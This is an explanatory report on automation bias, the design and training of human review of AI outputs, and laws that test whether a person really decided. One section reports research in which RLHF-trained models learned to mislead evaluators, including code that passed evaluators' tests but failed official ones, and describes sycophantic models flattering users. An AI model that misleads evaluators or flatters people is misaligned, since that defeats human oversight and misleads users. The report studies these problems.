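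Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong figures, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. The same may happen in offices like Nevada's, where rejecting a draft takes more work than signing it.

However, accuracy was similar with typing (68%) and without (66%), and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. Having to type also stopped people from changing correct figures. One likely reason is that someone who doubts a correct figure has to search the table for a better one, and may then find that there isn't one. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree, whether or not they had a good reason.

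Whether that is an improvement depends on the work. The researchers measured performance on seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. In an office where 97% of outputs are right, people have far more chances to change a correct output to a wrong one, so making disagreement take a little extra work could raise accuracy. If one missed error can take away somebody's income, the office should still prefer extra unnecessary objections to missed errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag doubtful figures and another correct them, so that the first has no reason to avoid flagging.

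Making suggestions easier to reject would not help with every error. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. People who don't know the rules need training or a different assignment.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had completed a survey about AI. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate, while those who liked AI accepted more wrong figures. But the sceptics also changed more of the correct figures, which is a reason for caution about staffing a review team with them, especially in an office where nearly all the figures are right.

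In the emissions study, a bonus made no meaningful difference, although Vasconcelos and colleagues found that paying people more for good work reduced over-reliance. The emissions study was a weak test of whether money matters, because its bonus was 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants, or an average of 7.5 pence each on a job that paid £1.95. Seeing the AI get its first three figures all wrong, rather than all right, also made no difference.

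### Asking for fewer approvals

Forcing steps, explanations and confidence figures all take time, and a person who has to approve hundreds of outputs will have little time for each. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The same reasoning supports asking for approval only where a person's review is likely to improve the decision.

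Suppose a coding agent takes 250 actions in a day and its user has 20 minutes to review them. If she has to approve every action, she has about five seconds for each. Among Anthropic's customers, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, if she has to approve only the irreversible ones, she has two to review, with ten minutes for each. Fewer prompts could also limit habituation. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and all the dangerous ones are irreversible, she should refuse about one in 80 prompts instead of one in 10,000.

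The hard part is choosing which actions to show the user. If the software misclassifies a destructive command as harmless, the user never sees it, however carefully they review the actions they are shown. Designers can limit the damage from such mistakes by restricting what the agent can do without approval, for example by having it work on a copy of the files.

Approvals also work better when the user knows something relevant, which may be why Claude Code's users reject far more plans than commands. None of the experiments described here varied the number or position of approvals while keeping the work the same, so the case for fewer approvals is based on this reasoning and on how poorly people handle many. A fair test would give two groups the same agent and the same planted dangers. One group would approve every command, and the other would approve only plans and irreversible steps. The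 test should count the harm that gets through in each group, because the second group will see fewer of the dangers.

### Matching the design to the advice

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's works best when the AI gives a score. A hotline worker who has listened to the call can record her own estimate of the risk in a few seconds, using information the score doesn't include. Her office can then track how often her estimate differs from the score. If the tool is much more accurate than its users and they have no extra information, showing the score first is probably better.

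With a drug alert, the doctor has already given a first answer by choosing the drug, so a forcing step would only add delay to a warning that is usually a false alarm. It would be more useful to suppress irrelevant alerts and show the patient's kidney function or genetic result beside the rest, so that a doctor who looks for only seven seconds can still see the relevant information.

When AI drafts a decision, the person responsible should record their own answer before the draft is generated. Requiring a referee to write a full ruling before reading the AI's version would remove most of the time saved, but she could enter her main findings and the evidence for them straight after the hearing, and the software could draft from those. The draft should link each finding to its source and list the documents it didn't use. Rejecting it should take one click, and someone else should be responsible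 for the rewrite.

When an agent is about to act, the best design on present evidence is to ask for only a few approvals, for plans and irreversible steps. Each request should describe the effect in plain words, such as "permanently deletes the customer database", because many users can't work that out from the command. By contrast, a forced pause before every single-line code completion would take more time than most completions save, and programmers can catch many of the errors with less effort by running the code.

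## Can training people or models prevent unexamined acceptance?

Redesigning an interface takes programming work, so many organisations start with something cheaper and simply tell people that the AI makes mistakes.

### Warning people about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether they had more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60:40 mix of cells. Participants could catch these errors just by looking carefully at the picture.

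In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read no figure. In the other two, the warning said more generally that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong:

| | AI, no warning | AI with warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
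| "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | – |
| General warning | 30% | 17% | – |
| General warning, repeated | 35% | 32% | 4% |

Students who read that 80% of the advice was correct misclassified 20% of these samples. Their results did not differ significantly from those of students given a figure stressing errors, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error instead of accuracy. There is better evidence that a figure stressing errors helped more than no figure, but that difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

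In the repeat, with 243 people, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and warned participants made about eight times as many errors as people working without the AI. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of these samples, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had AI help. The warning may therefore keep people from repeating the AI's mistakes once it is gone, although the difference between 24% and 15% was not significant.

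The warning may have had only a weak effect because people already knew what it told them. In the repeat, participants who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20%, whether or not they had read the warning. The true rate was 17%. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still had to look at each sample to find the errors.

### Letting people see the system fail

Experiencing an aid's failures seems to work better than being warned about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed how 23 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed to report two of ten faults during training.

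When the aid later missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only read the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen such a failure. At the next missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had apparently learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

The students learned only a narrow lesson, though. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of them followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not watch more closely for faults the aid had failed to report.

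Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether people who have seen an automated aid give one wrong diagnosis are less likely to follow the next. They told all 88 participants to always cross-check the aid. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20%) followed its first wrong diagnosis, while two of the 44 who had seen an earlier failure (5%) followed the second.

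Five of those 11 people opened every reading they needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong, but most of the five seem not to have taken in what they saw. An organisation that judged its reviewers' care by logging which documents they opened would have counted all five as careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, concluded in the same year that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This conclusion is fair if preventing the bias means eliminating it, but reducing it from 20% to 5% would be worthwhile in most offices.

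The spacecraft experiments were favourable to training in other ways. Participants had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, could check the readings with one click, and faced the critical failure within about two hours of the earlier one. The results do not show how people would behave six months later.

An office training people to review drafts should therefore show them real examples of each important kind of error, because practice at catching wrong statutes may not help them notice omitted documents. The office should also repeat the exercise, as airports do when they project fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. General instruction does not guarantee that people will catch errors. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse with wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI training.

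### Holding people responsible

Managers can also try to get people to check suggestions by holding them accountable for the result. *Automation Bias* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), the study of airline pilots that included the false engine fire, found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

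Experiments with students have been more encouraging. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if the researchers didn't hold them accountable.

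The effect of holding people accountable depends on what they are accountable for. An office that tells reviewers they are responsible for accuracy but ranks them by files closed has mainly made them accountable for speed.

Accountability also can't help people who have no means of checking. The hypothetical caseworker would save claimants an average of $400 by spending an hour with each transcript. Without the transcript, an hour spent rereading the draft might catch only 2% of the errors and save $10. Making her pay the whole loss herself would give her a much stronger reason to check, but she would still have no transcript to compare with the draft.

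She might instead protect herself by signing whatever the software drafts, or by avoiding only the kind of mistake she would be blamed for, as the elected judges did before an election.

### How approval can reward a wrong answer

The people who train AI models can have the same trouble as the caseworker. Developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which in its basic form works like this:

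1. The model produces two answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one, sometimes after a minute or less.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people choose.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

The procedure rewards a correct answer only if people can recognise it as correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and people accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 65%. Cutting the share of wrong answers to 30% would raise that rate to 75%. Making the wrong answers convincing enough that people accept 60% of them would also raise it to 75%, with no gain in accuracy. Training that rewards only approval would reward both changes equally.

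Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, passing two simple tests stood in for human approval. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

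| Wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong advice rose by about 24 percentage points for both sets of questions and 18 for programs, while the models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

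Evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer testing the later programs, but their tests worked less well. In one example, a program passed every test that evaluators wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely more on their own tests. This is de facto delegation without unexamined acceptance, because people checked the output but it still decided the result.

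### A disputed result

Later work has weakened this study's evidence on question answering. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model was never given the passage. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

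Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, but supplied the missing text and used a newer model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed around 50%.

However, the faults alone don't explain the original pattern. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong may have become more convincing. Even then, people would probably accept fewer wrong answers overall. If evaluators accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, as in the original study, they would accept about 20 wrong answers for every 100 answers given, compared with about 24 if 51 were wrong and they accepted 46.7% of those.

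The critique casts less doubt on the result for programs. The code had cut off about a third of the programming problems too, but in the LessWrong version, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect.

In a reply published there, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is unconvincing as a description of good training practice, but it closely matches the caseworker's situation. If a vendor trained its drafting tool on her signatures, it would be using the approval of someone who never sees the transcript.

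Live products have had a related problem called sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and other research in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, which the model called "incredibly powerful". Despite their criticism, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has made real systems behave misleadingly. But this evidence is mostly about what models write, and only Wen and colleagues measured how often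 people then accepted wrong answers.

### Training models to express uncertainty

One alternative is to train a model to express calibrated confidence, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that they could train GPT-3 to state fairly well calibrated confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, but they measured only the model's outputs, not how people responded to them.

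Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. The researchers wrote the uncertain phrases themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained model would hedge in the right places.

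Band and colleagues rewarded a model for text that led readers to make well-calibrated forecasts, and calibration improved in tests with both human and simulated readers. Reader calibration is a more useful target than approval because confident errors score badly once the right answer is known. However, this training requires questions with known answers, and a calibrated reader can still miss a particular error. Hedging can't reveal an omission that the model hasn't detected, and confidence figures have done little to help users in the interface experiments.

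### Training for the joint result

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself. Bansal and colleagues argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021) that developers should instead train it to maximise the expected result the person and the model achieve together, taking into account the person's time and the consequences of mistakes.

Imagine a reviewer who gets 85% of cases right on her own, whether they are easy or hard for the software. Tool A is right 90% of the time but doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Out of 100 cases, tool B gets 99% of the 70 easy ones and 60% of the 30 hard ones right, and it reliably labels which are which. Tool B is less accurate overall, at 87.3%. But if she accepts its answers on the easy cases and decides the hard ones herself, 94.8% of the decisions will be right, compared with 90% if she accepts everything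 from tool A.

The gain depends entirely on her doing those 30 cases herself. If she signs everything, tool B leaves her with more errors than tool A. Bansal and colleagues calculated the benefit on real datasets and did not test it with people. They assumed that a person would accept the advice or solve the case alone, whichever had the higher expected value, but few people in the automation bias experiments behaved that way.

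A model trained for the joint result might also learn when to offer no advice. Studies of how withholding advice affects people's decisions have had mixed results. When Jabbour and colleagues hid wrong scores from clinicians, unnecessary treatment fell but missed treatment did not. JetBrains hid code completions that programmers seemed likely to reject, which raised the acceptance rate. But a filter trained on acceptance hides the errors that people would have caught anyway and still shows the ones they would have accepted. To reduce unexamined acceptance, a developer would have to train the filter on whether suggestions turned out to be right.

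### Testing whether models support human agency

Researchers have also begun to test whether models leave decisions to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) scores AI assistants on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Scores were low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers, and more capable models did not consistently score higher.

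The benchmark measures only model outputs, not people's decisions. Language models write the users' requests and grade the replies. An assistant could score well for ending its answer with "the choice is yours" and still determine the choice by how it presents the options. The analysts who chose an agent's preferred method 86% of the time all had the final say. To test the benchmark's value, researchers could give people assistants with high and low scores, plant the same errors in both, and compare how many of the errors people accept.

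Developers' published rules for their models are even weaker evidence, because they describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and not to be sycophantic. The February 2025 version already included the rule against sycophancy, two months before OpenAI had to withdraw the flattering update.

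## What must an organisation show to prove that a person decided?

A policy that staff make the final decision shows only what the organisation intends. Critics of government algorithms often test such policies against the rate at which officials override the algorithms.

### Officials who rarely disagree

According to the digital-rights yearbook GISWatch, Polish job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8. The designers meant the resulting profile as advice, but clerks reportedly changed only about 0.6% of profiles.

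Prison staff in Catalonia are free to disagree with RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, but they depart from only about 3% of its scores, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Spanish police use the VioGén system to rate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer more abuse, and the rating determines her protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases.

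Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes from the 95% figure that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Martínez Cristóbal, writing about both Spanish systems, blames automation bias. But the Dane County bail trial showed that officials can agree with a tool most of the time even when it has little effect on their decisions.

These three rates also have their own problems. Spanish officers could raise the software's rating if they saw a higher risk. If they could not lower it, the 5% leaves out officers who thought a rating was too high.

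In Poland, clerks could influence the profile before the software produced it. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes some clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker, others who used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who got the profile she wanted by choosing how to record the interview had no reason to override it. The rules also made it difficult to change someone's category, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The 0.6% could therefore reflect some clerks deferring to the software, others giving up on changing the category, and others already having the profile they wanted.

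The Catalan figure is somewhat better evidence of influence. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied risk assessment in Catalonia, found the region's tool about as accurate as human experts and generally more lenient. If officials would be harsher on their own, they would probably disagree with the tool more than 3% of the time.

A known weakness in the tool would allow a better test. An audit of RisCanvi data from 2015 to 2020 found that the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). The prison service could check whether staff rated these inmates as riskier than the software did. If staff didn't, they missed a fault that their own knowledge of the inmates might have revealed.

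Outsiders can rarely run such tests. Spain had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation. The government has since overhauled the programme, according to *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025), so the 2014 figure may no longer describe what officers do.

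### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

Records of how long reviewers spend on each case can show more than override rates. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims whose treatment did not match a diagnosis that Cigna would pay for, and doctors signed the denials in batches.

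Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine procedures, and that because the reviews came after treatment, they did not deny anyone care.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is possible even if doctors reviewed a few claims carefully, but not many. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. So if the average is accurate, they examined almost none of these claims individually.

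The denials may have been correct, since a mismatch between treatment and diagnosis can be a good reason not to pay. Cigna's reply is relevant to how much harm the denials did, although a patient may still have to pay the bill. But it doesn't show that a doctor exercised any medical judgement. If the codes alone settle a claim, the doctor's signature only makes it look as if a medical review took place.

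### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant known in court as OQ asked SCHUFA to explain their score after a lender refused them a loan. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. Many suppliers of advisory software could make the same argument.

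Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice considered whether it applied to SCHUFA's scores:

1. There has to be a decision. The Court interpreted the word broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness.
2. The decision has to be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
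3. The decision has to have a legal effect on the person, or a similarly serious one. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to set up, carry out or end a contract with the person. Article 22 still covers the score even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

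The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law. The lender would have to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would not have to explain it.

The judgment doesn't ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed to them. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

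It also set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, that is good evidence that it relies strongly on the score, but it might have refused many of the same people because of their incomes. The bank could find out by having staff decide a set of closed applications again, with the score hidden on some of them at random.

### A duty to make oversight possible

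The EU AI Act regulates the tool and the reviewer's job as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

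These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, reports that most global companies now have until December 2027. McClune also complains that nobody says exactly how to comply.

Making people aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, and a warning barely helped in Vicente and Matute's repeat experiment. A company could train its staff, warn them about the bias and install an override button, and the staff might still miss most of the AI's errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes oversight possible, but an organisation needs other evidence to show that the oversight works.

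The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification is sensible, since working in pairs did little to help Skitka's students.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation assessing this must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act doesn't say how much involvement is enough, but it lets ministers specify what does and doesn't count.

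The Act also relaxed the old restrictions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about each decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

An organisation can therefore either show that a person was meaningfully involved or treat the decision as automated and provide these safeguards. If the hypothetical caseworker worked in Britain, her office would struggle to show that she was meaningfully involved. Treating her rulings as automated would at least give claimants a right to human intervention, but that would help them only if the person who intervened had the transcript.

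### Colorado's presumption

Colorado starts by assuming that the output mattered. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and other important services. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an output "materially influences" a decision under the Act if it is more than a trivial factor and also affects the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending someone.

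The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Rule 6.2 presumes material influence if an output ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding:

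- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had the expertise to understand the information

Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer can't rebut the presumption if the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list.

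In August the department had proposed two versions of the test. The first tested whether the person's judgement was independent of the output, and its first example of rebuttal evidence was a judgement recorded before the output became available. The second tested whether the person had reviewed other information and had the authority and knowledge to act on it. The adopted criteria closely resemble the second version but add time as a criterion.

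That makes them easier to document, but they mostly show that a person could have decided independently. Someone can meet every condition and still be swayed by the score, like the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment.

The Act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This exclusion presumably doesn't cover a tool like Nevada's, which recommends a ruling. The exclusion is still risky, because a draft or summary can leave out a fact that should have changed the decision. For example, a summary of a job applicant's file that omits her best qualification could hurt her as much as a low score, but it wouldn't count as material influence.

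An employer that fails to rebut the presumption must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days and, if the candidate requests a human review, complete one within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in that review, so the second reviewer can't simply approve another AI recommendation. Failing to rebut the presumption does not in itself mean that the employer discriminated.

The rules may not have much effect at first. Staney wrote on December 3 that they were not yet final, and that a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption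 and at least a year to comply, and complains that the state has not estimated the cost. The complaint about cost is fair, since small employers may find it burdensome to keep even basic records of each review.

California's new rules, which apply from the same day, are much easier to avoid. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The hiring manager in Colorado's example would probably meet this test, so California's rules would not cover the tool at all.

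### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares what 41 policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concludes that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies require. Green argues that requiring it anyway can make things worse, because it falsely reassures the public, makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who signed.

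Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Much of the evidence supports his diagnosis, from Skitka's flight simulations to the bail judges' overrides. Laws that exempt a tool because a person reviews its output also give organisations a reason to keep records of reviews that change nothing.

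But people sometimes catch serious failures, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did. A reviewer can also hear information that was not in the data, such as a claimant's explanation for missing a deadline. If a legislature dropped the duty without replacing it, an agency could remove the reviewer and keep the flawed tool.

Green's proposal is therefore more convincing as an addition to these duties than as a replacement. Evidence from before a tool's launch may not hold a year later, when staff have got used to the tool and the vendor has updated it, so the agency would have to repeat its tests. Officials and citizens can also approve a long technical justification without reading it, which weakens public review.

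### Evidence for each test

The laws ask different questions, so no single record will answer them all:

| Legal test | Evidence worth collecting | Evidence that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA: does the user draw strongly on the score? | Decisions on the same kinds of cases with the score shown and hidden at random | A contract stating that the lender decides |
| EU AI Act: can people oversee the system effectively? | Share of planted errors caught, by type of error, and whether staff notice a failing tool | Certificates from a course on automation bias |
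| UK: was human involvement meaningful? | The reviewer's own findings, recorded before seeing the output, and answers to questions about the file | A signature or a high number of edits |
| Colorado: did the person review other information, with enough time, authority and expertise? | Time available compared with time needed, notes on the other information, past overrides that managers let stand, and results on cases decided without AI | A policy allowing staff to disagree |

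Time is the easiest of these to check. If a careful review of one candidate takes 15 minutes, a hiring manager with 40 candidates needs ten hours. If the manager's calendar shows two hours for all the reviews, the employer will find it hard to claim that the manager had the time reasonably necessary.

Records of a reviewer's information and authority need more interpretation. A log can show that someone opened a document, but people can open a document without taking it in, as in the spacecraft experiments. Short notes on what the reviewer found and how it affected the decision are better evidence. For authority, an organisation should look at what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the tool. If managers reversed their overrides or marked the reviewers down for working slowly, the reviewers had little real authority to disagree. A quota for overrides would not help, because staff could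 meet it by rejecting good outputs.

The laws also usually concern one decision about one person, whereas audits measure rates. In the earlier example, an office's rulings match the draft 72% of the time when it is hidden and 96% when it is visible. If seeing the draft never leads anyone to rule against it, then 24 of every 96 matching rulings, or a quarter, would not have matched had the draft been hidden. That is strong evidence about the office, but a particular claimant can't learn from it whether her ruling was one of them.

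To answer her, the office needs a record, made at the time of the decision, of what the reviewer knew and concluded before seeing the draft. It also needs the audit, because reviewers can learn to write plausible notes without checking much. An office that can produce neither should tell claimants that the software effectively decides, and give them an appeal to someone who has the transcript and enough time to read it.
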